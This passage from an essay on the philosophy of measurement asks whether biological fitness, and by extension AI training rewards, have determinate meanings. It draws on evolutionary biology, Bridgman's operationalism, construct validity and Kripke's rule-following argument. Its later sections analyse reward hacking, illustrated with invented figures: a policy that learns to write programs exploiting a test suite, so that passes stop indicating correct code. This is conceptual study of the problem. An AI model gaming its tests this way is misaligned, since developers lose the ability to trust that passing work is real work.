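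Mathematical biologists had reached the same quantity independently. It is the exponential of a growth rate that Tuljapurkar derived for populations in randomly varying environments. Cohen and Heyde applied that rate to striped bass in the Potomac River in 1985, and Pence and Ramsey report that the resulting figure for average growth was highly accurate.

### When the limit exists

Pence and Ramsey give three conditions that guarantee a limit. The line must have some chance of surviving to any later date. The random process behind the probabilities must be stationary, meaning that the chances of good and bad years stay the same over time. The growth rate must also be bounded in a technical sense. Biologically, this means that selection must not depend on how crowded the population is, and that the population's size must not fluctuate chaotically, since a line that keeps fluctuating this way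 may have no long-run growth rate. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists density dependence as one of the conditions, which is the reverse of what Pence and Ramsey require.) Pence and Ramsey therefore accept that their formula is not a complete answer. For the excluded cases, they refer to more general versions in adaptive dynamics, the branch of mathematical biology that studies whether a rare mutant can invade an established population.

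The condition about crowding is restrictive because density limits the growth of all biological populations, as Smith, Doulcier and colleagues point out in *Why there are so many definitions of fitness in models*. If a habitat can hold at most $K$ animals, then $\phi$ never exceeds $K$, and $\ln(K)/t$ shrinks towards zero as $t$ grows. $F$ can then be at most 1, and two types whose lines both persist get the same value however much their numbers differ. Adaptive dynamics avoids this by measuring how fast a type grows while it is still rare. But that rate depends on which population the type is invading, so it is no longer a property of the type in a fixed environment.

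Extinction is a further problem because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. The formula therefore gives a fitness of zero to any organism with even a slight chance of leaving no descendants, and every real organism has such a chance. Pence and Ramsey admit that it is unrealistic to assume survival. One of their remedies is to treat a line as extinct once it falls below some small size, but this can undo one of their results. They compare a type that always has one offspring with a type that has an even chance of none or two. Both have an expected number of one, but the line of the variable type is almost certain to die out eventually. It survives for ten generations with a probability of about 0.14 and for a hundred with a probability of about 0.02. If an extinct line counts as zero, the steady type has a fitness of 1 and the variable type has a fitness of 0. If an extinct line is instead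 given some small positive size to keep the logarithm finite, both types have a fitness of 1, because the logarithm of that size is fixed and its effect vanishes when divided by an ever larger $t$. Counting extinct lines as zero therefore ranks these two types correctly but gives every real organism a fitness of zero.

### Counterstrategies as possible futures

Brandon's correction term needed a new variable whenever a competitor's response made another feature of reproduction matter. Pence and Ramsey's formula does not, because the possible futures it covers already include every possible response. Suppose that predators may or may not learn to look for a bird's second nest. $\Omega$ contains histories of both kinds, each with its probability, and $\phi$ gives the number of birds in each. A new counterstrategy can change the probabilities without changing the form of the formula. If the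 formula worked in all cases, no new strategy would require a new formula.

Brandon objected to long-term definitions of fitness in 1990, arguing that selection acts on the organisms alive now and so can't be sensitive to what their descendants may do in the distant future. Pence and Ramsey reply that uranium's half-life also refers to what will happen over a very long time, yet the atoms decay as they do because of their present state. The comparison works for defining fitness, but not for estimating it. Physicists can estimate a half-life from a short observation because the chance of decay stays constant, and nobody has a comparable reason to expect a bird's descendants to keep the same chances of surviving and reproducing.

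Measurement therefore remains a problem. Pence and Ramsey concede that the difference in fitness between two organisms may depend on a descendant too many generations ahead to measure. They answer that the long-run quantity often reduces to easy-to-use short-term measures. That reduction assumes there are no delayed effects, which counting one generation can't confirm. A biologist who counted only the offspring of the flies with the sterility mutation would find nothing wrong.

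A quantity can be well defined even if nobody can measure it, and a definition is all that Pence and Ramsey need to answer Bouchard and Rosenberg. But an arms race that keeps producing new strategies is hard to reconcile with the condition that the process is stationary. A snail's chances are not constant if its predators keep acquiring new ways to open shells. The limit may still exist, but the conditions no longer guarantee it. The conditions are easier to meet if the race eventually settles into a recurring pattern, and experiments can test whether real arms races do so.

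### Ecological fitness and the evidence from counts

Bouchard and Rosenberg preferred to look for unity in the causes of reproduction. On the ecological view, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states in Daniel Dennett's form, $x$ is fitter than $y$ if $x$'s traits let it solve the design problems set by the environment more fully than $y$'s traits do. Design problems include finding water and escaping from hawks. This definition matches how people ordinarily explain success in nature, and it doesn't mention offspring.

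This definition is hard to make precise, however. The entry points out that there are as many design problems as there are features of the environment that affect survival, and that this number is probably uncountable. There is also no obvious way to compare solutions. If one plant stores water better and another resists frost better, we need to know how much each ability matters before we can tell which is fitter. The natural measure is how much each contributes to leaving descendants, but using it brings back the circularity the definition was meant to avoid. We would also have to decide which environment counts, since an organism may meet drought in one place and frost in another.

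Some biologists and philosophers have proposed a common scale that does not rely on offspring. Leigh Van Valen suggested that a fitter community is one that controls more energy. This would cover systems whose offspring are hard to identify, such as termites that live together with a fungus. The encyclopedia notes that this measure has trouble with lineages that become more efficient in controlling energy. Bouchard later proposed that a lineage is fitter than another if it has a greater tendency to persist for some length of time $Z$, but $Z$ is left open. J. M. Thoday's similar definition of 1953 used a period such as 100 million years. Pence and Ramsey criticise this deadline as arbitrary, since nothing justifies counting what happens in the year before it and ignoring the year after.

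The best argument for ecological fitness concerns drift. Suppose biologists measure the fitnesses of two populations as 7:3, but the next generation's offspring are in the ratio 5:5. The mismatch may be due to chance, a wrong measurement, or both. (The encyclopedia sets aside the possibility that the principle of natural selection is false.) If fitness is only a tendency to reproduce, the evidence for 7:3 must come from counts of offspring in earlier generations. Those counts may also have been due to chance, and checking them would require still earlier counts. The regress ends only if we can detect differences in fitness in some other way, for example by observing that one population escapes hawks and the other does not.

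Offspring counts can distinguish selection from luck better than this argument implies. If each offspring is an independent draw and there are ten in total, a true ratio of 7:3 gives the favoured population five or fewer about 15 per cent of the time. With a thousand offspring, an even split would be practically impossible. Experimenters can also start many copies of the same two populations. Chance will push the copies in different directions, whereas a real difference in fitness will tend to push them all the same way. So the regress is a serious obstacle mainly for a small wild population with a single history, where knowing how the organisms live and die is the best way to tell selection from luck. Even then, ecological knowledge may show that a difference is real without showing how large it is.

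### Irreversible change and mutation

Doulcier, Takacs and Bourrat (2021), in *Taming fitness*, accept that fitness is a propensity but doubt that one number can represent it. A fair die has an average score of 3.5, and so does a loaded die that lands only on one or six, equally often. The average fully describes the probabilities when there are only two possible outcomes, as with a coin, but an organism's number of offspring can take more than two values.

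Doulcier and colleagues' main argument uses a game with a die and two coins. The red coin nearly always lands heads, the blue coin nearly always lands tails, and a player scores a point for every head. If the die selects a coin afresh in each round, the player's average score approaches 0.5, whatever happened at the start. The same is true if the coin changes only when the die shows a six. But if a single throw at the beginning fixes the coin for the whole game, the average approaches a number near 1 or near 0, and 0.5 is a bad forecast either way. They compare this last case to peppered moths in a pale forest that a new factory may darken for good. Birds have trouble seeing moths that match the colour of the bark. If the change is permanent, an average over both kinds of forest is a poor predictor of what will happen to either kind of moth.

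Pence and Ramsey's formula would still give a number here. Suppose, with invented figures, that a line of pale moths multiplies by 1.1 per generation in a pale forest and by 0.9 in a dark one, and that the forest is equally likely to be permanently pale or permanently dark. Then $F=\sqrt{1.1\times0.9}\approx0.995$, which correctly describes the whole set of possible futures, although the line grows at that rate in none of them. Unlike ordinary luck in survival, this kind of chance doesn't average out in a larger population.

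One could restore the forecast by considering a period so long that factories open and close many times. But over such a period, mutation makes some descendants of pale moths dark and vice versa. Doulcier and colleagues argue that the founder's colour then matters less and less, until the two growth rates are the same. Suppose that dark moths have 1.2 offspring on average and pale moths have 1.0, and that one offspring in a hundred differs in colour from its parent. Ignoring chance, a line founded by either kind eventually grows by a factor of about 1.19 per generation. $F$ is therefore the same for both founders, even though selection favours dark moths.

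This is a problem for the definition as well as for forecasts, but the founder can still have a lasting effect. In the same example, a dark founder has about twenty times as many descendants as a pale founder at every late date. $F$ loses this difference because it divides by $t$, but a measure that compared the sizes of the two lines directly would preserve it. So even if we knew every possible line of descent and its probability, we would still have to choose how to summarise them.

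Feedback between organisms and their environments makes it harder to find a suitable period. Ferns that grow under trees do better than pioneer weeds in an undisturbed rainforest, but the weeds do better after a clearing. The weeds then help form soil, which prepares the way for the ferns to return. A fair comparison would have to include the whole cycle of clearing and regrowth. For organisms as different as mammals and cyanobacteria, it would have to cover a period long enough for even atmospheric changes to be reversible, including the rise in oxygen that cyanobacteria caused about 2.4 billion years ago. Doulcier and colleagues argue that every organism would have the same fitness over so long a period.

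They conclude that no general value of fitness can both explain and predict. A useful measure has to be restricted to environments that can turn into one another, and to a period short enough for mutation to be negligible. Adaptive dynamics works this way, by computing fitness over short periods and joining the results. Pence and Ramsey wanted a general measure, and they accept that other measures are more useful for particular purposes, so the disagreement is smaller than it first appears. But the example with mutation suggests that generality has a drawback even for them.

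### Assigned and derived fitness

André Ariew and Richard Lewontin had already argued in *The Confusions of Fitness* (2004) that "fitness" refers both to Darwin's idea of how well an organism is suited to its way of life and to the numbers that population geneticists use to calculate how common a type will become. They also distinguished reproduction *by* a type from reproduction *of* a type. If a plant that carries two variants of a gene fertilises itself and has four offspring, its type has reproduced four times, but on average only two of the offspring will carry both variants and so belong to that type. Pence and Ramsey reply that their formula concerns individuals, and that a later organism either is a descendant of a given individual or is not. That answers the objection, but it also means that $F$ alone can't predict how common a type will become.

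Smith and colleagues find a similar division within the models. Modellers assign each type some measure of short-term survival and reproduction, then derive a longer-term outcome from it. In J. B. S. Haldane's model of 1927, each member of a large population leaves one surviving offspring on average, and a carrier of a new mutation leaves $1+s$. Haldane used these values to derive the probability that the mutation escapes early extinction, which is about $2s$. With a different variance $\sigma^2$ in the number of offspring, the probability becomes $2s/\sigma^2$. For an advantage of 1 per cent, the probability is 2 per cent if the variance is 1 and 1 per cent if the variance is 2.

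Two derived measures of fitness can rank the same organisms differently. Let a type give birth at rate $b$ and die at rate $d$. Its mean number of offspring per lifetime is $W=b/d$, and its growth rate per unit of time is $r=b-d$. With $b=0.2$ and $d=0.1$, $W$ is 2 and $r$ is 0.1. A second type with both rates doubled has the same $W$ and an $r$ of 0.2. After a fire that kills most of the population, selection favours the second type because it recovers sooner. But the chance that a single new mutant escapes extinction depends on $W$ and the variance in offspring number.

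Smith and colleagues also describe a case where the best strategy depends on the measure. An annual plant's seeds either germinate or wait in the soil, and plants that germinate in a drought year leave no seeds. If every seed germinated every year, the first drought would destroy the line, so the long-run growth rate is highest when some seeds wait. But when more seeds germinate each year, the plant's numbers fluctuate more, and a small line is more likely to die out by chance. The germination rate that gives a new type the best chance of taking over is therefore lower than the one that maximises its growth rate. In their model of a series of such takeovers, choosing the winners by their chance of taking over led to a lower germination rate than choosing them by growth rate.

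Smith and colleagues recommend assigning rates of birth, death and growth to organisms and deriving whatever long-term measure suits the question. On this view, the various measures are related because modellers derive them all from births and deaths, and there need be no further quantity called fitness that they all approximate. The approach also accommodates cases in which two types coexist because each does better when it is rare. Asking which type will take over is of little use in these cases, so Smith and colleagues propose adding up a type's abundance over time, from its arrival to its extinction.

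### Fitness without a single ranking in yeast

Any formula that gives each organism a single fitness number also ranks them. If the intermediate type is fitter than the ancestor and the late type is fitter than the intermediate, then the late type must be fitter than the ancestor. Biologists call a relation without this property non-transitive, and rock-paper-scissors is a familiar example.

In 1983 Charlotte Paquin and Julian Adams reported that yeast lineages grown on a continuous but limited supply of glucose adapted repeatedly, yet became less fit than some of their predecessors. Buskirk, Rokes and Lang (2020), in *Adaptive evolution of nontransitive fitness in yeast*, think the experiments probably compared separate lineages that lived in the same vessel at the same time, rather than ancestors with their direct descendants. That would be less surprising, since ecologists know many cases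 of non-transitive competition between contemporaries.

Buskirk and colleagues used frozen samples from a long evolution experiment to test a direct line of descent. They took clones from one population at the start, after 335 generations and after 1,000 generations, and grew them against one another in pairs. The intermediate clone was 3.8 per cent fitter than the ancestor, and the late clone was 1.2 per cent fitter than the intermediate one. But the late clone often lost to the ancestor, which it should have beaten by about 5 per cent if the advantages added up. It could win only if it began above a certain frequency.

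The explanation was a virus that lives inside yeast cells. It makes a toxin that kills yeast that lack the virus, and it makes its host immune. The ancestor had both the toxin and the immunity. The intermediate clone had lost the toxin but kept the immunity, and the late clone had lost both. The ancestor's toxin could therefore kill the late clone, but the intermediate clone posed no such threat. When Buskirk and colleagues removed the virus from the ancestor, the late clone won by 4.3 per cent at every starting frequency. Giving the virus-free ancestor the intermediate clone's virus instead of the original one had no significant effect on fitness, so the intermediate clone's advantage came from changes in the yeast's own genes.

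They then examined 142 populations that had evolved under the same conditions. By generation 1,000, about half had lost some or all of their ability to kill, and about 10 per cent had lost both killing and immunity. The first steps towards non-transitivity were therefore common, but the full pattern was demonstrated in only one population.

This refutes the idea that "fitter" is a single ordering if the ordering is meant to hold regardless of the competitor. A defender can reply that fitness is always relative to an environment, which here includes the toxin. Without toxin, the late clone is the fittest of the three. With enough toxin, the immune clones beat it. Each environment may then have a consistent ranking, and the apparent contradiction comes from combining results from two environments. The reply seems right, but the competitors themselves produce the toxin, so the environment changes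 as one of them becomes more common. We therefore can't describe the environment fully without saying which clones are competing and in what numbers. Pence and Ramsey's formula in its basic form excludes cases of this kind.

### Hosts and parasites from different times

A ranking can also break down over the course of an arms race. Biologists test for this with time-shift experiments, in which they expose hosts from one period to parasites from earlier, the same and later periods. This is possible with organisms that survive freezing or lie dormant for years. If both sides escalate, hosts should resist earlier parasites well and later ones badly. If the race goes in cycles, parasites should do best against hosts from their own time or the recent past, because an old defence can become useful again once parasites can no longer overcome it.

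Angus Buckling and Paul Rainey (2002) found escalation when they let the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* evolve together with a virus that infects it. The bacteria became resistant to a wider range of viruses, and the viruses became able to infect a wider range of bacteria. In that respect, one could rank later types above earlier ones. But populations that started out identical evolved differently, and bacteria were best adapted to the viruses from their own population. The ranking within one population therefore did not extend to the others.

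Alex Hall and colleagues (2011) studied the same bacterium and virus for longer and found that the escalation slowed. They attribute this to the growing disadvantages of versatility, since a virus that can infect many types of bacteria, or a bacterium that can resist many viruses, does worse in other ways. Selection continued, but it increasingly favoured different types at different times. Ellen Decaestecker and colleagues (2007) found a similar pattern outside the laboratory. They revived water fleas and their bacterial parasites from layers of mud at the bottom of a pond, and found that parasites from the same layer infected the water fleas more successfully than parasites from earlier or later layers. No generation of parasites was simply better at infecting hosts than another, but the harm that parasites did to infected hosts increased steadily over time.

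If arms races usually end in fluctuations around a stable pattern, the chances facing each side might be roughly stationary in the long run, as Pence and Ramsey require. Hall and colleagues think this outcome may be common, because other biologists have reported similar trade-offs in many species. But the bacterial experiments concern one pair of species in simple laboratory conditions, and resistance and infectivity are only parts of fitness. In the water fleas' parasites, one trait fluctuated while another kept rising, so a race that has stopped escalating in one respect may not be stationary as a whole.

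## When having many measures makes a meaning indeterminate

"Fitness" could have a definite meaning even if no list of its measures is ever complete. Builders measure length with tapes and surveyors with lasers, yet nobody concludes that a field has no definite length. An argument from many measures to an indeterminate meaning needs a further premise about how measures relate to meanings. Operationalism, a theory of meaning from physics, seems the obvious place to find one.

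### Bridgman's operationalism

The physicist Percy Bridgman produced pressures nearly 100 times higher than anyone had before. Every known gauge failed, so he had to keep devising new ones, which gave him reason to ask what "pressure" meant where no gauge worked. In *The Logic of Modern Physics* (1927) he wrote of concepts in general that "the concept is synonymous with the corresponding set of operations", and by operations he mainly meant measuring procedures. Hasok Chang explains the view and its history in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009).

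Bridgman's main example was length. We measure a room with a ruler and the distance to the moon by timing a light signal, and for a distant star we need a much longer chain of reasoning. Bridgman held that these different operations define different concepts, which strictly should have different names. He let physicists keep a single name as long as the procedures agree, within experimental error, wherever both work. But he thought this agreement was only a practical reason for keeping the name, and didn't prove that the procedures measure the same quantity.

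If each procedure defines its own concept, as this theory holds, then ruler-length and light-length are two concepts, and both are definite. Brandon's formulas for fitness would likewise define many properties, each with a definite value, and every test suite for programs would define its own kind of correctness. An operationalist faced with many measures should conclude that one word has many meanings. Indeterminacy follows only if we also insist that the word has a single meaning and find that nothing determines which one it is.

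Operationalism also has serious problems. Carl Hempel objected in 1966 that it would endlessly multiply concepts of length and temperature, when science aims at a simple and unified account of what we observe. Scientists often change how they measure something as they learn more about it, and on Bridgman's view each new procedure would define a different concept. Donald Gillies pointed out in 1972 that if a procedure defines a concept, there is no point in asking whether the procedure is valid. One of the test suites that the Qwen Team found required a spelling mistake in a program's output. A strict operationalist would have to say that the suite defined the correctness it measured, so programs without the mistake really were incorrect.

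Bridgman later conceded that his talk of synonymy went too far when taken out of context. Even in 1927, he had treated some theoretical quantities differently, taking the existence of many measures as a sign that there is something definite to measure. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought the stress inside a solid body was physically real because several independent operations could reveal it, whereas an electric field could be detected only through the forces and charges that define it.

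### How thermometers came to measure one quantity

The history of temperature shows how imperfect instruments can come to measure a single quantity. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) describes how people first judged temperature by touch. The height of a column of mercury has no obvious connection with how hot something feels, but the two turned out to rise and fall roughly together. Observers agreed much better about the mercury than about the feeling. Mercury readings also revealed regularities that touch had missed, such as the fact that samples of the same material melt at nearly the same reading. The kinetic theory of heat later explained why mercury expands. By then, when a thermometer reading conflicted with touch, people attributed the error to touch, although it had been the original standard.

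People also had to extend thermometers to new ranges. The eighteenth-century potter Josiah Wedgwood wanted to measure the heat of his kilns, which were hot enough to boil mercury and melt glass. He noticed that clay shrinks at high temperatures, and he built a scale by assuming that it shrinks in proportion to the temperature. His zero was red heat, which is above the boiling point of mercury, so his scale did not overlap with the mercury scale. When people asked what his degrees meant in Fahrenheit, he converted them using the expansion of silver, which covered the top of the mercury scale and the bottom of his own. This conversion gave 21,877°F for his air furnace.

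The chemist John Frederic Daniell did not believe figures like this. Wedgwood's scale put the melting point of silver at four and a half times the temperature of red heat, yet anyone who had worked with silver crucibles knew that silver melts very soon after it glows bright red. Daniell could make this criticism without a better thermometer because people already knew that a fire warms whatever it acts on and that burning more fuel produces more heat. Chang concludes that even the practical meaning of a concept is broader than any procedure for measuring it, because we can melt iron without measuring how hot it is. Similarly, software users can tell that a program has lost their files without seeing its test suite.

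Physicists speak of the temperature of the sun and the temperature of the gas in a room, although the procedures for measuring them don't overlap at all. Bridgman would not have allowed this, but Cronbach and Meehl do, because one well-supported theory connects both procedures to the same quantity.

### Partial definitions and construct validity

Between a complete definition and a mere list of procedures there is a third possibility, which the philosopher Rudolf Carnap worked out in "Testability and Meaning" (1936–37). Suppose we define "soluble" as "if you put it in water, it dissolves". In the logic that Carnap used, an "if" statement counts as true whenever its first part is false, so a match that burned up without ever touching water would be soluble. He replaced such definitions with reduction sentences:

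$$W(x)\rightarrow\bigl(S(x)\leftrightarrow D(x)\bigr)$$

If $x$ is in water ($W$), then $x$ is soluble ($S$) exactly when it dissolves ($D$). This sentence leaves open whether a match that was never put in water was soluble. We can add a second sentence, for example about chemical composition, that covers some of the remaining cases. But the two sentences together then imply the empirical claim that no object is soluble by one and insoluble by the other. If there is such an object, we have to give up at least one of the sentences.

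A single software test is also a partial definition, because it specifies the correct output for only one input. Further tests extend the definition. When two tests contradict each other, the programmers have to consult something other than the tests to decide which to keep.

Chang cites Uljana Feest's view that many psychologists came to treat operational definitions as partial and temporary specifications of how a concept is used. For example, Edward Tolman, who studied problem-solving in rats, measured hunger by the time since the animal last ate. Cronbach and Meehl point out that a theorist who thinks of hunger as a need of the body's tissues won't accept this as the whole meaning of hunger, since it ignores how much energy the animal has used.

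Psychologists call this problem construct validity. A construct is an attribute they suppose people have, such as creativity, and expect test scores to reflect. The problem arises when no single criterion defines the attribute, so researchers have to judge a test by whether its results fit everything else they believe about the attribute. They can sometimes put bounds on how much of the variation in scores reflects it. Suppose that creativity is by definition independent of knowledge, and that a creativity test correlates 0.40 with a test of arithmetical knowledge. The square of the correlation is the share of variation the two tests have in common, so at least 16 per cent of the variation in creativity scores has nothing to do with creativity. If the test also correlates 0.60 with success at a laboratory puzzle that calls for creativity, then at least 36 per cent tentatively reflects creativity,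 which puts the true share between 36 and 84 per cent.

They also borrow a distinction from Harold Gulliksen that applies to training by reward. A test is a valid measure of intellectual functioning if coaching that raises pupils' scores also improves their thinking in school, and a poor measure if only the scores rise. This check works only because teachers can observe schoolwork separately from the test. Developers who want to know whether training has taught a model to program or only to pass its tests likewise need some way to observe its programming separately from those tests.

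### Four situations that look alike

A single property may have several measures. The expansion of mercury and of silver both indicate temperature, and if they disagree, at least one reading is wrong. The remedy is to find out which and recalibrate.

Alternatively, a definition may be incomplete. Before 1905, physicists could judge whether two events in the same place happened at the same time, but this did not fix what "at the same time" meant for events far apart. Einstein supplied a rule that distant events are simultaneous if flashes of light sent from each arrive together at the midpoint between them. On Bridgman's reading, there was no answer for earlier physicists to find until somebody chose a convention. This indeterminacy is real, but it affects only the cases that the definition leaves out, and a decision can remove it.

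Evidence may also leave two candidates open even though one of them is right. Cronbach and Meehl imagine a test whose scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed a psychology exam. The test might measure proneness to anxiety or academic ambition. Further studies could separate these. In the example, the scores correlate 0.68 with an established anxiety scale and 0.45 with how tense the students seem to their fraternity brothers, but hardly at all with the students' career aims. That makes ambition an unlikely explanation.

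It can be hard to tell an incomplete definition from missing evidence, and Cronbach and Meehl conflate the two. They write that a construct gets its meaning from the laws in which it occurs, and that we "do not yet know precisely what anxiety is" because we have not yet found all those laws. We are missing evidence if the undiscovered laws already determine what anxiety is, but the definition is incomplete if only the laws that psychologists have accepted so far can determine it.

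The remaining possibility is that no fact determines which candidate is correct, however much evidence we gather and however carefully we try to complete the definition. Whether this ever happens is controversial. Saul Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) presents the best-known argument that it does, which Kripke found in Wittgenstein's later work.

### Kripke's "quus"

Suppose that a woman has only ever added numbers smaller than 57. Asked for 68 + 57, she answers 125. A sceptic tells her that she should have said 5, because by "plus" she has always meant a different function, called quus. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke’s Wittgenstein* gives Kripke's definition:

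$$x\oplus y=\begin{cases}x+y & \text{if } x,y<57\\ 5 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Her past answers fit quus exactly as well as they fit plus. The sceptic admits that it is absurd to suggest she meant quus, but says that if the suggestion is false, some fact must make it false. He grants her a perfect memory and access to every fact about her own mind and behaviour. If she still can't find a fact that makes "plus" mean plus, he concludes that no such fact exists, rather than that she doesn't know it. She can't escape by adding a rule to complete the definition, because the sceptic can give the words of any rule a deviant meaning too.

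One natural reply is that she means plus because she is disposed to answer with the sum. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) reviews difficulties with this reply. Some numbers are too large for any human brain to handle, so her dispositions do not distinguish plus from a function that differs from it only for those numbers. Simon Blackburn answers that something can have dispositions we cannot test, as a glass is disposed to break if struck on Alpha Centauri even though no ordinary glass will ever get there. Paul Boghossian replies that the glass could be the same glass on Alpha Centauri, whereas a person would need a brain the size of the universe to add such numbers. Mistakes are another difficulty. Someone who always forgets to carry will answer 28 to 19 + 19. If her dispositions fix what she means, she has correctly computed some other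 function, when we want to say she added wrongly.

David Lewis held that she means plus because adding is more natural than "quadding", which treats large numbers differently for no reason. Boghossian doubts that any notion of naturalness covers both physical properties and mathematical functions. Other philosophers treat meaning plus as a basic fact that we can't explain in terms of anything else, but Kripke thought this left it mysterious. John McDowell rejects the puzzle because it assumes that understanding a word always involves interpreting it. The solution that Kripke attributes to Wittgenstein accepts that there is no fact of the kind the sceptic demands. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that, on this view, we may still say she means plus if her answers agree with ours in enough cases.

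None of these replies has won general acceptance. But the sceptic's argument, if it works, applies to every word and every rule, and it doesn't depend on arms races. Kripke considers the suggestion that a person who adds works like an adding machine, and rejects it along with the others. The argument applies equally to a scoring program, because the computer that runs it is finite and can break down. So it gives no special reason to doubt that a reward has a definite meaning. Anyone who accepts that a pocket calculator adds can also accept that a test runner computes a definite function.

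### Two scores for one model

A recent AI evaluation shows how to apply these distinctions. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of game-like environments without instructions, so a player has to discover the rules and the goal by trying things. In September 2026 the organisation behind it, ARC Prize, published two results for OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 62.7 per cent under one procedure and 99.9 per cent under another.

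The procedures use different harnesses, a harness being the software that connects a model to a test. With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes that it chooses to keep. With the Provider Adapter harness, the software also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations, using features that OpenAI designed for it. The two headline scores also come from different settings for how much reasoning the model does. With the setting held constant, the pairs are:

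| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Two imperfect measures of one quantity, like mercury and silver, should roughly agree where both apply. These two differ by 36 points at the highest setting and by about 80 at the lowest setting that uses any reasoning. The gaps are always in the same direction and are too large to put down to chance. Bridgman would say that the two procedures define two concepts. A simpler description is that one scoring rule was applied to two systems, a model with its own notes and a model with its reasoning preserved. A stopwatch measures the same quantity whether or not a runner wears shoes, but "How fast is she?" has no single answer until we say whether she is wearing them.

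So "Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3" was an incomplete description, and both numbers are definite once we name the harness. ARC Prize now plans to publish both with labels. Leaving the label out can cause errors. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announced that the model had reached the benchmark's ceiling with 99.9 per cent, and many reports compared that figure with the 7.8 per cent of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the older model's score came from the Standard harness, and that TNW had made the same mistake itself. Astra scored 62.7 per cent on the Standard harness, which is an eightfold improvement, whereas the mismatched figures suggest nearly thirteenfold.

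Whether the Standard harness or the Provider Adapter better measures a model's ability to cope with the unfamiliar is a question of construct validity. ARC Prize prefers the Standard harness for comparing models, and believes that a future AI with fully general abilities should succeed under it. One could object that human players remember their earlier moves without having to choose what to write down, so the Provider Adapter seems the fairer comparison with people. Evidence could help, for instance about which score better predicts success at other unfamiliar tasks. But "ability to cope with the unfamiliar" may be too loose a phrase for evidence to settle the question completely, and then somebody will have to decide what the phrase should cover.

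### The arms-race argument restated for rewards

Adapted to rewards and completed with the premises it needs, the argument runs as follows:

1. Any strategy for earning a high reward may meet a counterstrategy, such as a repair by the designers or a new move by an opponent.
2. Some counterstrategies call for a new operational measure of the intended quality.
3. There is no limit to the number of possible strategies and counterstrategies.
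4. So the set of measures stays open, and no measure in it is right in every case.
5. Some of these measures disagree about the same behaviour, and nothing in the measures themselves ranks one above another.
6. A reward has a single meaning, and nothing but the measures can fix it.
7. So no fact settles what the reward means, and its meaning is indeterminate.

The first four steps follow the biological argument. Bouchard and Rosenberg stop there, and they could not accept a version of premise 6 about fitness, because in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy version of their argument, the many formulas are measures of one property. Anyone who cites their argument to show that rewards have no determinate meaning therefore has to add a premise that its supporters reject. That premise can't come from Bridgman either, since he would deny that a word with many measures has a single meaning.

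### Where rewards differ from fitness

The most important difference is that designers intend something by a reward. This counts against premise 6, because their intention gives the indicated sense a standard that doesn't depend on any particular test suite. Intentions can be vague, but the resulting indeterminacy is often limited. Suppose that of 100 programs that pass, 90 are clearly correct, 4 are clearly wrong, and the designers have never decided whether the other 6 count as correct. The chance that a passing program is correct then has no exact value, but it lies between 90 and 96 per cent. The designers can narrow the range by deciding those 6 cases, just as Einstein settled what distant simultaneity would mean.

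Designers may also disagree with one another. Cronbach and Meehl describe two psychologists, one of whom uses "aggressiveness" only for open attacks on others, while the other includes repressed hostility. The same evidence can convince the second psychologist that a test measures aggressiveness and the first that it doesn't. If two members of a team differ like this about what counts as good code, a pass means something different by each member's standard, though it may be quite definite by either one.

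Natural selection, by contrast, has no intended quality to miss, so premise 2 works differently in the two cases. Biologists need a new formula when the old one wrongly predicts which type will leave more descendants, whereas developers need a new test when the old one passes a program they consider wrong. They can call that program an exploit only if they already have a standard beyond the tests. Premise 2 therefore depends on such a standard, which contradicts premise 6. The conclusion would still not follow if, as a defender could say, developers who change a test have merely changed their minds about what to reward, because they would be replacing one definite meaning with another.

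Step 4 fails for the computed sense as long as nobody changes the scoring program, because a new strategy only gives the program a new input. In the same way, the formula for the nesting birds only received a new input when predators learned to look for a second nest. If designers repair the scoring program, they produce a sequence of functions, each of them definite while it is in use.

Premise 1 depends on where the counterstrategies come from. Among organisms, a variant that beats a common strategy tends to spread without anyone noticing a problem. Designers have to discover an exploit before they can respond to it, and they may abandon the reward instead of repairing it. Their repairs also share an aim, so successive test suites may come to agree better with one another and with the intended quality, as thermometers did, though this isn't guaranteed. The parallel with biology is closest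 when a system is rewarded for beating another learning system. Counterstrategies then arise without any designer choosing them, and they can change what a high score indicates about skill while the rule for winning stays the same.

These differences give the learned sense much less protection. Neither the designers' intention nor the definite function that the scoring program computes settles what a trained system pursues. The system's behaviour in training may fit several different aims, much as the woman's sums fit both plus and quus. Further evidence might show which aim is the right one, as it would for the test that could measure either anxiety or ambition. Or the system might have no single aim. Whether it has one depends on whether anything in how it works, or in how it would behave in new situations, favours one of these aims.

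## A fixed reward and an optimiser whose strategy changes

Training against a fixed reward is simpler than an arms race, in which both sides change. Developers leave the scoring procedure alone and only the policy changes, so if a high score comes to mean something different, the cause must be a change in the policy's strategy.

### One test suite before and after training

Suppose that 20 per cent of the programs a policy writes at the start of training are correct and 1 per cent are exploits (these figures are invented). The test suite passes both kinds and fails everything else. The table shows the policy through two stages of training.

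| Stage | Correct | Exploits | Pass rate | Passes that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 20% | 1% | 21% | 95% |
| After training | 50% | 40% | 90% | 56% |
| After more training | 30% | 65% | 95% | 32% |

The computed sense is the same in every row. The indicated sense falls from 95 to 56 per cent in the first stage of training, even though the policy now writes more than twice as many correct programs.

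A pass has lost more of its value as evidence than these percentages suggest, because correct programs were also rarer at the start. At first, only one of the 80 wrong programs in every 100 passed, so a correct program was 80 times as likely to pass as a wrong one. After the first stage, 40 of the 50 wrong programs pass, so a correct program is only 1.25 times as likely to pass. A pass originally raised the chance that a program was correct from 20 to 95 per cent, but now raises it only from 50 to 56 per cent. A fail still shows that a program is wrong, since every correct program passes.

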